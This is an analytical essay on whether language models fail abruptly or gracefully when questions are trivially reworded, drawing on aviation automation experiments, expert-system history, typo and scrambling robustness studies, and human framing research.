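# Do trivial input changes show that general AI models fail abruptly rather than gracefully?

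## Brittle automation and the argument from trivial changes

In engineering and in human-factors research (the study of how people work with machines), brittleness is a system's tendency to work well within some range of conditions and fail suddenly outside it. A system shows graceful degradation if its performance instead declines in proportion to how far conditions depart from the ordinary. For example, as a car leaves the city, an analogue radio station fades into hiss, while a digital one stays clear for longer and then cuts out.

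A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text in reply to a piece of text called a prompt. A model can answer a question correctly and then get it wrong after somebody rewords the question, changes its layout, adds irrelevant text or appends a string of characters. An edit is a trivial change if it leaves the task and its correct answer the same. Critics cite these failures as evidence against the claim that general models, unlike older automation, lose performance gradually at the edge of their competence.

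Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, trace brittleness in automation to scenarios that its designers did not anticipate. The usual safeguard is to keep a person "in the loop" to make the final decision. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, likewise supports keeping human controllers because neither automation nor its designers can foresee every possibility in a complex environment.

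Human oversight is a safeguard only if the person knows when to overrule the machine. A tool whose output slowly gets worse gives its user time to grow suspicious. A brittle tool gives good advice for months, which is a sound reason to trust it, and then gives bad advice that looks just like the good advice. The failure is hidden because the user has no reason to expect it and the system gives no warning.

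### The flight-planning experiments

The best-documented case comes from commercial aviation. For *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994), Layton, Smith and McCoy built software that helped pilots change their route in mid-flight, usually because of a storm. They randomly assigned thirty airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to three versions of the software, with ten pilots using each.

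In the simplest version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on navigation points, and the software calculated fuel, arrival time and altitudes. In the second, the pilot could also set the maximum acceptable turbulence and precipitation, and the software found the shortest route within those limits. In the third, the software searched automatically as soon as it detected a problem with the original route, and displayed an alternative with no predicted turbulence or precipitation. The pilot could accept that route, search again or draw a different one.

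All three versions showed the same weather maps, current and forecast for one hour ahead. The route search treated each storm's predicted position as certain, so a route that narrowly cleared a predicted storm met the "no precipitation" limit as well as one that cleared it by a hundred miles. Because the search selected the shortest acceptable route, it would often leave little clearance. If the forecast was wrong by more than that clearance in the direction of the aircraft, the route would no longer be clear of the storm, so even a modest error could make it dangerous.

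In calm or simple weather this hardly mattered. Each pilot worked through four cases in the same order, and in three of them every plan the pilots chose was acceptable. The search helped in the second case, a flight from Oakland to Joliet with a line of thunderstorms across its path. Four of the ten pilots who could only draw routes went south, into headwinds, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group never opened the wind display. Nineteen of the twenty pilots who had the search went north.

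Layton and colleagues designed the third case, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, to expose the gap. Thunderstorms were scattered over a wide area, with tops between 28,000 and 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000. With the strictest limits on turbulence and precipitation, the search returned a route to the east that ran between two severe storm cells and very close to the forecast position of another intense cell. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and the two cells could have grown together. With the limits loosened to light turbulence and light precipitation, the search returned a better route to the west. So the more cautious setting, which the third version used by default, produced the more dangerous route. The pilots saw that route introduced with the same wording as in the other cases.

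The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose the route that the automatic search displayed, or a similar one.

| Case | Route from the automatic search | Drawing only | Search on request | Automatic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | north of the storm, reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | north, best on fuel and time | at most 6 | 9 | 10 |
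| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | east, between two severe cells, poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | north, slightly quicker | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same pilots, that one of the designs caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment. The factor is correct, but it compares four pilots with one. Layton and colleagues give no significance test for that result, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.3 for four in ten against one in ten, so chance could easily produce the difference. The first case is much firmer evidence that the display changed what pilots did. Nine in ten of those with the search took its route, against two in ten of those without, and the differences between the groups were significant at the 0.004 level.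 But that route was reasonable, so the firmer evidence comes from the case where the advice did no harm.

Six of the ten pilots who were automatically shown the poor route rejected it. This is somewhat reassuring about human oversight, but four misses in ten is a bad rate when the route runs between two thunderstorms.

Layton and colleagues reject "overreliance" as too shallow a label for how the four came to accept it, because these pilots did more than press a button. Nine of the ten in the automatic group worked out alternatives both east and west in detail, more than in either other group. Several generated the western route, saw moderate turbulence predicted for the last third of the flight, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then fell back on the eastern route already on the screen, without testing it equally. At least one said afterwards that the western route was preferable.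 He knew enough to overrule the machine, but the order in which he saw the options kept him from using that knowledge.

In the first case, by contrast, a pilot who drew his own route had to choose each leg in turn, and he had to zoom in to choose the leg past the storm. There he saw how close the direct leg ran to the bad weather, and he began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots who had the automatic search looked at the finished route on the national map and thought it looked fine. The researchers had expected the automatic version to discourage thought about uncertainty, but they did not predict the effect in this case. They admit that, as designers, they had overlooked the same uncertainty as their subjects.

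Keeping people busy doesn't fully solve the problem either. One pilot in the drawing-only group chose the same poor eastern route, one leg at a time, without a suggestion from the software. Another flew so far around the storms that he burned 24 per cent more fuel than the western route needed.

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes how the team then ran an identical experiment with 27 dispatchers, the airline ground staff who plan flights and follow their progress. In their paper on both groups, Smith and colleagues conclude that a brittle system's recommendation can push people strongly towards a poor decision. Dispatchers and pilots do different jobs, so the effect does not seem to be specific to pilots.

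The effect does not appear everywhere. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, in *Weasel*, looked for it among 18 members of the US Army and Air Force, using software that lists the courses of action open to an enemy. In one of their three scenarios, the software's list left out every plan in which the enemy covered all the approaches, and two expert judges scored that list very low. The users' own lists were on average no worse with the software than without it (p = 0.51). A few people did copy the omission (the paper gives the number as three in one place and five in another), while only one person made the same mistake without the software. Four of the five had written their own list before they saw the software's, so the delay did not protect them. According to Hayes and colleagues, the flight-planning team had found that such a delay did help. Hayes and colleagues attribute their milder result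 to the type of failure, arguing that an incomplete list is less dangerous than a single risky recommendation. That seems plausible, since a user can add to a list but can only accept or reject a route.

Designers are still working on the problem of brittle tools. Rayo, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Making Brittle Technologies Useful*, call the effects of such tools an important focus of research on complex systems where people and machines share the work. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compares software that recommends a course to pilots in an emergency with software that helps them assess their surroundings throughout the flight but makes no recommendations, to avoid biasing them.

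### Expert systems and the connectionist reply

The word "brittle" came into AI largely through expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and sold in large numbers to companies in the 1980s. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to identify bacterial infections and propose antibiotics. An expert system matches the facts of a case against the conditions of its rules. When the rules cover the case, its conclusion can be as good as a specialist's. But a fact that no rule mentions has no effect, however important it is, and the program still prints a conclusion in the usual form.

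Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, liked to illustrate brittleness with a skin-disease program that diagnoses measles when given a description of a rusty car. In 1986 he, Mayank Prakash and Mary Shepherd used the word in the title of their paper presenting Cyc, a plan to write down by hand the common sense that expert systems lacked. The same year John Holland, a pioneer of learning algorithms, published the essay *Escaping Brittleness*, in which he sought a solution in programs that learn their own rules.

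Rules with sharp conditions also make a system's output change abruptly. If a rule applies above 38 degrees, a patient at 37.9 and a patient at 38.1 can get different diagnoses. Some systems, such as MYCIN, attached degrees of confidence to their rules, which made these changes less abrupt but did not help with facts that no rule mentioned. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces* states that expert systems and optimisers are brittle because their knowledge is likely to be incomplete for any complex real-world task.

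David Rumelhart and James McClelland offered a rival picture in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), the two-volume work that revived interest in neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength, or weight. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and passes on a signal that depends on the total. The network's knowledge is stored in the weights. In many such networks it is distributed, meaning that each fact depends on many weights, which also help store other facts. This school of research is called connectionism.

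Connectionists claimed graceful degradation as one of the main attractions of this design. They meant two things by it, the first of which concerns damage. Losing one line can stop a rule-based program completely, whereas losing one signal usually has little effect on the output of a unit in a distributed network. If the unit receives a hundred signals of similar size, losing one changes the total by about one per cent. As more units fail, performance declines without breaking down at any single point. Rumelhart and McClelland compared this with the gradual decline of a diseased brain.

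The second meaning concerns faulty input. One of the book's demonstrations is a small network that stores the age, education, marital status and occupation of the members of two imaginary gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Given a description with one wrong detail, the network can still retrieve the man who fits it best, because the correct details outweigh the wrong one. A strict database query with the same mistake would return nothing.

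Present-day language models are neural networks, far larger than anything in that book, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that they share the property. The connectionists described the loss of a few units among many, and noise in a few features of a description whose other features were right. In both cases, the argument relies on the disturbances being small enough for the rest of the network to outweigh. It does not guarantee that a reworded question is a small disturbance of that kind, and it does not cover input that someone has chosen so that its effects add up.

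### From flight planners to language models

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text will continue. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted to numbers. Given a prompt, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, then adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of the draw, the same prompt can produce a different answer on a second run. Any test of rewording has to separate this variation, called rerun noise, from the effect of the rewording itself. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly.

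These models are general in the sense that one network answers questions about tax law, chemistry and cooking without separate rules for each. This removes the most obvious cause of brittleness in older software, because no designer had to list the situations in advance. But it also removes a way to identify the software's limits. Layton and colleagues could state in one sentence that their route search ignored uncertainty in the forecast, and an airline could have used that to warn its pilots to distrust the software in unstable weather. Nobody wrote down the rules by which a language model answers, so users can't inspect them to find where they stop working.

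Trivial changes have become a popular test for this reason. Take the question "A baker makes 12 loaves and sells 5. How many are left?" One can reword it ("Of the 12 loaves a baker made, 5 have gone to customers"), put it in capitals, add that the baker's sister plays the violin, or put meaningless punctuation at the end. The answer is still 7, and a person who can answer the first version can answer the rest. If a model gets the first right and another wrong, ignorance of subtraction does not explain the failure well. A flip is a switch from a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse, when a particular question is changed in a trivial way.

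The argument against graceful degradation then runs as follows.

1. A system degrades gracefully only if small departures from ordinary conditions bring small losses of performance.
2. Rewording a prompt, changing its format, adding irrelevant text and appending a string are small departures.
3. General models suffer large losses under these changes.
4. Nobody can tell beforehand which inputs will fail.
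5. The losses persist as models improve.

The conclusion is that general models keep the hidden, abrupt failures of older automation and have them in new places.

The first three premises together support the part of the conclusion that says the failures are abrupt. The fourth supports the part that says they are hidden, and it is independent of the others because a system can fail abruptly and still give warning. Layton and colleagues proposed adding an alert to their planner that would warn the pilot when a route ran too close to a developing storm, or would keep the route off the screen. That would have made the search much less dangerous, though no less crude. The fifth premise supports the word "keep", because if each new generation of models lost less than the last, the argument would describe a defect of young technology, like the unreliability of early aircraft engines.

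The first premise uses "small" twice, and each use needs a scale. For the flight planner, we can measure in miles how far a storm strays from its forecast. There is no equally obvious unit for the distance between two wordings of a question. Losses in performance are also hard to measure, because an average score can stay the same while many answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

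Much of the dispute is about the second premise. The four kinds of edit are small to a human reader, who attends to the question rather than its wording. But the network receives tokens, and a barely noticeable change of spelling or spacing may replace many of them. A defender of the models can therefore argue that the input changed a lot by the measure that matters to the network, so a large loss of performance is consistent with graceful degradation. The critic replies that people have to rely on the system and can only judge the size of a change as people do. If an edit looks trivial to the user and the answer goes badly wrong, the user is in the pilots' position, whatever happened to the tokens. The critic seems to have the stronger argument about safety, though the defender may have the stronger one about how networks work.

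Trivial changes also differ from the flight planner's case. The planner failed when the weather changed in a way that mattered, from a single slow storm to scattered, fast-growing ones, and a pilot who knew the software's weakness could have looked at the sky and been on guard. A trivial change leaves the problem the same, so the "new places" in the conclusion are questions that the model has just shown it can answer, well inside what anyone would take for its range. These failures are harder to guard against than the planner's because there are no unusual conditions to warn the user. They are also a less exact example of brittleness, which by definition is failure outside a range of conditions. Errors scattered through the whole range could equally be a sign that the model is generally unreliable, with no boundary where failure begins.

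Finally, the argument is about the model alone, whereas the aviation experiments measured what people did with the machine's advice. Six in ten pilots rejected the poor route because they knew something about Texas thunderstorms that was missing from the software. Someone who asks a language model about an unfamiliar field has no such knowledge to check the answer against.

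## What graceful degradation requires of a language model

The argument's first premise is that small departures from ordinary conditions should bring only small losses. Checking a system against it requires a degradation curve, which plots performance against distance from those conditions. The analogue radio's curve slopes down as the listener moves away from the city, while the digital radio's stays flat and then drops vertically.

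Distance for a radio is measured in kilometres, but *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021) defines it for machine learning as how far an input lies from the model's training data. The survey mainly covers vision systems, and the goal it sets is to make the drop in performance as small as possible, which is not quite the same as making it gradual. A model that loses no performance up to some distance and all of it beyond that may have a smaller average drop than one that declines gradually from the start.

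The definition is hard to apply to language models because outsiders rarely see all the text they were trained on. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) points out that these models also go through several rounds of training on different material, and that the material for each round is "often only partially observable".

OLMo's developers published its training text, so *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) could count how often the word sequences in a statement occur in that text. It treated statements made of rare sequences as distant from the training text. The counts correlated strongly with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model's own predictions. As statements became more distant, the signals inside the network that separate true statements from false ones weakened consistently. This steady decline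 is closer to what engineers mean by graceful degradation than to the brittleness in the paper's title.

They also left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of sizes. Its signal scored only 0.59 on ordinary statements, where guessing would score 0.5, while the larger models scored at least 0.94. A signal that starts near guessing has little room to fall, so its flat curve would have looked like robustness.

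### Harder, noisier and reworded questions

Someone who calls general models graceful may mean that performance falls gradually as tasks get harder, as the input gets noisier, or as the wording varies. These are different claims. For example, a question about how many loaves a baker has left after making 12 and selling 5 gets harder if he bakes for nine days and sells a different fraction each day. It gets noisier if a third of the letters are out of place. It is only reworded if the 5 loaves "have gone to customers" instead of being sold.

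A model that degrades gracefully under one kind of change may not do so under another. It may cope with misspellings because its training text contained many of them, but that doesn't suggest it can handle a problem involving nine days of fractions. Similarly, a model whose accuracy declines slowly as calculations get longer may still change its answer to a short one when somebody rephrases it.

To test the difficulty claim, researchers have to measure difficulty by something other than the model's success rate, such as the number of steps in a task. Otherwise, the success rate falls with difficulty by definition. Suppose a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. It will then solve 90 per cent of ten-step problems and 37 per cent of hundred-step problems. Its success rate falls gradually as steps are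 added, even though each failure is complete.

We can measure noise by counting the damaged letters, but changes in wording have no such unit. If a rewording leaves the task and its answer the same, the distance that matters to the user is zero, so by the first premise the loss must be about zero. Even a well-established gradual decline under noise therefore doesn't excuse a model that changes its answer when the question is reworded.

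### Who believes it

People more often assume that general models fail gradually than argue for it at length. Connectionists had promised graceful degradation, and the textbook *Connectionism and the mind* (Bechtel, 2002) still lists it among the attractions of their approach.

Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, described early AI programs as having a plateau of competence with "steep descents into complete incompetence" at the edges. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, a critique of common claims about language models, quote this description but concede that "unfamiliar inputs no longer completely break the system". They cite no source for this. Since two sceptics grant the point in passing, most of their colleagues probably take it for granted.

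Their example of the optimistic view is *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the report that introduced the term "foundation model". It describes pretraining, the initial training on a mass of unlabelled data, as "an effective, general-purpose way to improve accuracy" on data unlike the training data. But a model can be more accurate on such data and still fail abruptly when the data differs a little more. According to the report's own summary, researchers lack a clear understanding of when these models fail.

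Developers hold a more practical version of this idea. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes using the intelligence of agents (models that use software tools in a loop) "to handle issues gracefully". It reports that telling an agent when a tool is failing and letting it adapt "works surprisingly well", but gives no figures. It also warns that in such systems "minor changes cascade into large behavioral changes". The company's engineers back the model up with automatic retries and saved checkpoints, which suggests that its own adaptability is not enough.

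"Brittleness" is also used more loosely, which adds to the confusion. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) treats brittleness as the known weakness of narrow AI and defines it as a loss of performance when inputs depart from the training data. By that definition, a system whose performance declines gradually is brittle too, so the term no longer contrasts with graceful degradation.

Rogers and Luccioni think present systems are still brittle, but in a different way. They quote the AI researcher François Chollet, who wrote in 2019 that such systems are "unable to make sense of situations that deviate slightly from their training data". For newer models, they point to sensitivity to the wording of prompts. They also ask what "robust" could mean other than perfect. An engineer might settle for "sufficiently useful in practice", and Rogers and Luccioni accept that models may meet this standard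 where conditions are sure to resemble the training data. They doubt that many applications offer such conditions, because topics, language and even the correct answers to factual questions keep changing.

### Evidence from unfamiliar and noisy text

Some evidence supports the concession. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained thirteen models on one kind of text and tested them on another. Some were older designs and others were pretrained Transformers, the family to which today's language models belong. When rating how similar two sentences were in meaning, an older network lost over 35 per cent of its score on unfamiliar text, while the score of RoBERTa, a pretrained model, rose slightly. BERT, another pretrained model, learned from telephone conversations to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It scored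 81.4 per cent on telephone conversations, 82.3 on letters and 80.8 on face-to-face conversations.

This was a large improvement on what came before. But the difference between letters and telephone calls cannot be measured, so the experiment could not show how performance changes as inputs become more different. Hendrycks and colleagues also excluded inputs designed to cause errors, arguing that these often have little to do with real-world performance.

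Later results were less consistent. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, compared ten models and found the pretrained ones less robust than older designs when the data was noisy. *Beyond Clean Text* (2026) tested how well models detect events in Bangla text containing spelling and speech-recognition errors, scoring them out of 100. BanglaBERT large, a specialist model of the BERT type, lost 14.6 points, while Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, lost only 2.7. Llama degraded more gracefully by this measure, but it started at 57.6 and BanglaBERT at 68.9, so the two scored almost the same on the noisy text, at 54.9 and 54.3.

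The best-known evidence on how accuracy changes as the input gets worse comes from scrambled text. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) shuffled the letters inside words, so that "Jon Rahm won the" became "oJn amRh wno het". In one test they used mathematical word problems with five possible answers, raising the share of scrambled words in steps and leaving the numerals intact. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent.

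| Words scrambled | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 66.9 | 52.8 | 46.9 |
| 20% | 66.5 | 49.6 | 40.9 |
| 50% | 67.7 | 40.9 | 40.9 |
| 100% | 64.2 | 29.9 | 26.8 |

GPT-3.5-turbo comes close to the textbook definition of graceful degradation. Its score fell by 1.6 to 2.9 points with each additional tenth of the words scrambled, ending not far above the 20 per cent expected from guessing. GPT-4's score hardly fell, even on text that most people would struggle to read. This is impressive robustness, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 would fail gradually or abruptly, since the digital radio's curve is also flat for most of the journey before the sound cuts out.

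The same team also scrambled news reports and asked questions about them. A model may guess some answers without reading the report, so they took its score when random letters replaced the report as the floor. Their measure is

(accuracy with scrambled text − floor) / (accuracy with original text − floor).

When every word in the report was scrambled, GPT-4 kept 87.8 per cent of the benefit it got from the readable version. Cao and colleagues could not explain why, but they found that further training on partly scrambled text made a smaller model, Llama-2-13b, much better at the task. At least some of this robustness can therefore come from training on such text.

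These models are now several generations old, but newer ones show a similar decline when their input contains typing errors. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that performance fell continuously as the typo rate rose from zero to 10, 40 and 70 per cent. It fell most on tasks that need reasoning. The Qwen models' score on school mathematics fell from about 40 to about 27 at the 70 per cent rate, while their score on judging whether one sentence follows from another barely changed at 10 per cent. The way performance declines on easy tasks is therefore a poor guide to how it declines on hard ones.

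Small amounts of noise can noticeably reduce a model's performance. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that the score of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, dropped from 91.26 to 86.45 per cent at a typo rate of 5 per cent. Most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typos.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured the shape more finely. They ran 18 language models on 1,000 sentences and damaged up to half of the words or characters, in small steps. Instead of marking answers, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to the next token before and after the damage. If ε is the share of units damaged, the average agreement between the two follows

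agreement(ε) = A·e^(−kε) + (1 − A),

where A and k are constants fitted to each model. This curve has no cliff, but it is steepest at the start, so the first few errors do more harm than the same number added later. When the damage consisted of deleted words, the 18 models' curves nearly coincided.

Their result is about probabilities, but users receive answers. A tiny shift in probability can change which answer is most likely if two are almost tied, and a large shift may not change it if one is far ahead.

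The kind of noise also matters, because the same rate of damage can change the input by different amounts. Tao and colleagues found that, at the same rate, replacing characters disturbs the tokens four to ten times as much as deleting words, because one wrong character can break a familiar token into several unrelated pieces. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) shows a similar contrast. Wrongly replaced characters reduced accuracy substantially, while homophone errors, in which the typist gets different characters with the same sound, reduced it by 0.004 on average, although they changed the meaning of the text.

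Abrupt failures do occur, mostly in small models. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that noise cut Gemma3 1B's score on a multiple-choice test from 42.99 per cent to zero. Random guessing should score higher than that, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in a form that could be marked. When the researchers changed the prompt and restricted the tokens that the model could produce, its score on the noisy questions recovered to over 40 per cent, so the noise evidently had not removed whatever it needed to answer them.

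### How an average can be smooth when the failures are not

The noise claim has reasonable support as a claim about averages. Whether this is enough for graceful degradation depends on what happens to individual questions.

Two hypothetical systems always answer the same ten questions correctly. Adding a little noise lowers average accuracy to 90 per cent in both. System A now has a 90 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, while system B still always answers nine of them correctly but always fails the tenth.

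System A has degraded gracefully. Its errors vary from run to run, so a user can raise the success rate to 97 per cent by asking three times and taking the majority answer. Any disagreement among the three answers is also a warning. In system B, a user who asks the tenth question gets the same wrong answer each time, and the consistency makes it look trustworthy. Worst-tail degradation, the average loss among the worst-hit tenth of the questions, does distinguish the systems, since it is 10 points in A and 100 in B.

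Average accuracy can fall gradually even when every question fails abruptly. If each of a hundred questions fails completely at its own level of noise, one at 1 per cent, the next at 2 per cent, and so on, average accuracy falls by exactly one point at each step. Similarly, if a hundred cars with digital radios of varying quality leave the city, the number still receiving the station falls gradually, though each driver hears it cut out suddenly.

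The first premise is sound if "losses" means losses on individual questions, but the smooth curves above do not show that language models meet its requirement. A gradual drop in the average can't confirm graceful degradation, though a sudden one would be enough to refute it. A company that sorts a million customer emails and can tolerate some mistakes may reasonably care only about the average, but a pilot with one storm ahead has to care about the individual answer.

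### Flips and rerun noise

Gains can also cancel losses in a model's score. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 questions right, and someone then rewords all the questions. The first model loses 4 right answers and gains none, so its score falls to 76. The second loses 10 and gains 10 others, so its score stays at 80.

| | Right before | Right after | Accuracy ratio | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
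| First model | 80 | 76 | 0.95 | 4 |
| Second model | 80 | 80 | 1.00 | 20 |

The accuracy ratio is accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it. By that measure the second model is perfectly robust, although rewording changed the result on a fifth of the questions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) caps the ratio at 1, so even a net gain counts as no change. In Cao and colleagues' table, GPT-4 gets seven fewer of 254 questions right with full scrambling than with none, but the accuracies don't show how many answers went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

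Flips look like the better measure for this purpose, but rerun noise would produce some of them anyway. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that it is right on one run and wrong on the next is p(1 − p). The chance of wrong then right is the same, so two identical runs differ with probability

2p(1 − p).

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, two independent runs of the same prompt will differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 0.18 when p = 0.9 and 0.5 when p = 0.5. A critic who rewords 100 questions with p = 0.9 and finds 18 flips has no evidence that the rewording mattered, because sending the original prompts twice would have produced about as many.

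The score alone isn't enough to predict how much rerun noise to expect. A model that scores 80 per cent on 100 questions may get the same 80 right every time, so there is no noise. Or it may have an 80 per cent chance of getting each question right, and then about 32 results will differ between two identical runs. The second model's 20 flips could therefore be a serious effect of rewording or no effect, and the only way to find out is to rerun the original prompts.

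Ideally, researchers would rerun the reworded prompts too. If rewording changes the chance of success from p to q, a run of the original and a run of the new version differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average rerun noise of the two versions (the chance that two runs of the same version differ) leaves (p − q)². A fall from 0.9 to 0.5 produces flips at a rate of 0.5, against an average rerun noise of 0.34, so the excess is 0.16. Comparing with the original's noise alone can mislead, because a question with p = 0.5 flips half the time even if the new version always fails, and that is the same rate as the original's rerun noise.

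The choice of questions can also distort the count. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) added typos only to questions that each model had already answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent and could only go down. Such a test misses wrong answers that typos would have turned into right ones. If the model's answers are sampled randomly, some of the losses would have appeared without typos.

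A model's answers to an identical prompt vary enough in practice to matter. Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and his colleagues took 719 hypotheses from business research papers and asked ChatGPT ten times, in the same words, whether the research supported each one. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT*, ChatGPT was right 76.5 per cent of the time in 2024, with GPT-3.5, and 80 per cent in 2025, with GPT-5 mini. It got 66.3 per cent of the hypotheses right on all ten tries in 2024 and 72.9 per cent in 2025. For several hypotheses, it answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

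The errors were very unevenly spread across the hypotheses. If ChatGPT had had the same 80 per cent chance of getting each hypothesis right, it would have got only about 11 per cent of them right ten times in a row. It did best on hypotheses in which one thing affects another through a third, and worst on those in which the strength of an effect depends on circumstances. This fits the difficulty claim, but a ranking of question types doesn't show how accuracy changes as difficulty increases.

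Accuracy differed much more between hypotheses that the research had supported and those that it had not. In 2025 ChatGPT correctly identified only 16.4 per cent of the unsupported ones. These figures imply that a program that always answered "supported" would have scored at least 76 per cent. Someone who asked twice about an unsupported hypothesis would have got the same wrong answer both times in at least 70 per cent of cases, so asking again would usually not have revealed the error.

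## When a change of input is trivial

The second premise is that rewording, reformatting, adding irrelevant text and appending strings are small departures from ordinary conditions. It sounds plausible because these edits look trivial, but people call an edit trivial for any of three reasons: the original and edited texts have the same truth conditions (the circumstances that would make a statement true), the task has the same correct answer, or people actually respond to both versions in the same way.

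Putting the question about the baker's loaves in capitals is trivial in all three senses. Adding that his sister plays the violin changes the truth conditions, because the text is now false if the baker has no sister, but the answer is still 7. Conversely, "Seven loaves are left" and "There are seven loaves left" have the same truth conditions, but the correct word count is 4 for the first and 5 for the second. A pollster can ask whether the government should "forbid" something or "not allow" it. The two questions mean the same thing and neither has a correct answer, but people often respond to them differently.

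The argument that models don't degrade gracefully works only if the input change leaves the correct answer the same, since otherwise a changed answer is not an error. But much of its appeal comes from the claim that a person wouldn't make the same mistake. Psychologists have tested parts of that claim.

### How people respond to reworded questions

The best-known experiment is the disease problem in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Students chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the first programme. Another 155 students read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths, so that the first would leave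 400 people dead. Only 22 per cent chose it. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently after reading the other version. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

They call the two versions "effectively identical". Their experiments with gambles avoid a possible objection to this example, that a promise to save 200 people leaves open what happens to the other 400. In one experiment, 85 people considered a game with a 75 per cent chance of ending immediately with no prize. Before the game began, they had to choose what they would receive if they got past that stage, either a sure $30 or an 80 per cent chance of $45. The sure $30 was chosen by 74 per cent. Another 81 people chose between a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $45. This is the same choice, since 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, but only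 42 per cent chose the $30 gamble.

People can prefer either option in these problems without making a mistake, though it is inconsistent to switch. Another of the experiments does have a wrong answer. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25 per cent chance to gain $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75 per cent chance to lose $1,000

Most people (73 per cent) chose the sure gain with the risky loss, which gives a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. Only 3 per cent chose the opposite combination, although it is plainly better, with a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750. When 86 other people saw the two combinations already worked out, all of them picked the better one. The edit wasn't strictly trivial, because it did the adding up for them. Still, most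 people missed the right answer in the original layout, even though everyone in the second group recognised it, and critics of language models complain of much the same thing.

Survey researchers have studied smaller edits. In an experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg asked half of a sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. More people refused to allow the speeches than wanted to forbid them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran similar experiments in the 1970s and described them in a 1981 book on survey questions. *Forbid Or Allow?*, an article by Frankovic, CBS News's director of surveys, gives two later American cases. The table shows the percentage of people who opposed each activity.

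| Activity | Would "not allow" it | Would "forbid" it |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches against democracy (published 1941) | 62 | 46 |
| Marriage between black and white people (1989) | 32 | 19 |
| Speech by an admitted communist (1989) | 35 | 34 |

Frankovic gives Rugg's result as 75 against 54 per cent, which excludes people with no opinion. The last two rows come from the same survey in the same year. The same pair of words made a difference of 13 points on one subject and almost none on the other, so nobody could have told from their dictionary meanings alone whether the edit was trivial. Frankovic adds that differences of ten points or more are the exception.

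These effects seem to hold across samples. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, tried to replicate thirteen psychological findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten replicated consistently, including the disease problem and the difference between "forbid" and "allow".

Other wording effects depend on who is answering. In a 1974 telephone survey, Schuman and Presser asked Americans whether an opponent of religion should be "allowed to speak" in their community, and 65.8 per cent said yes. When the wording was "allowed the freedom to speak", 71.7 per cent did. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in the United States and ten other countries. The extra words changed the answers in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not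 in the other six countries. Silber and colleagues attribute this variation to how much each culture values freedom. A critic who says that an edit would not change any person's answer should therefore specify which people, and preferably test them.

### Numbers that do not belong in the sum

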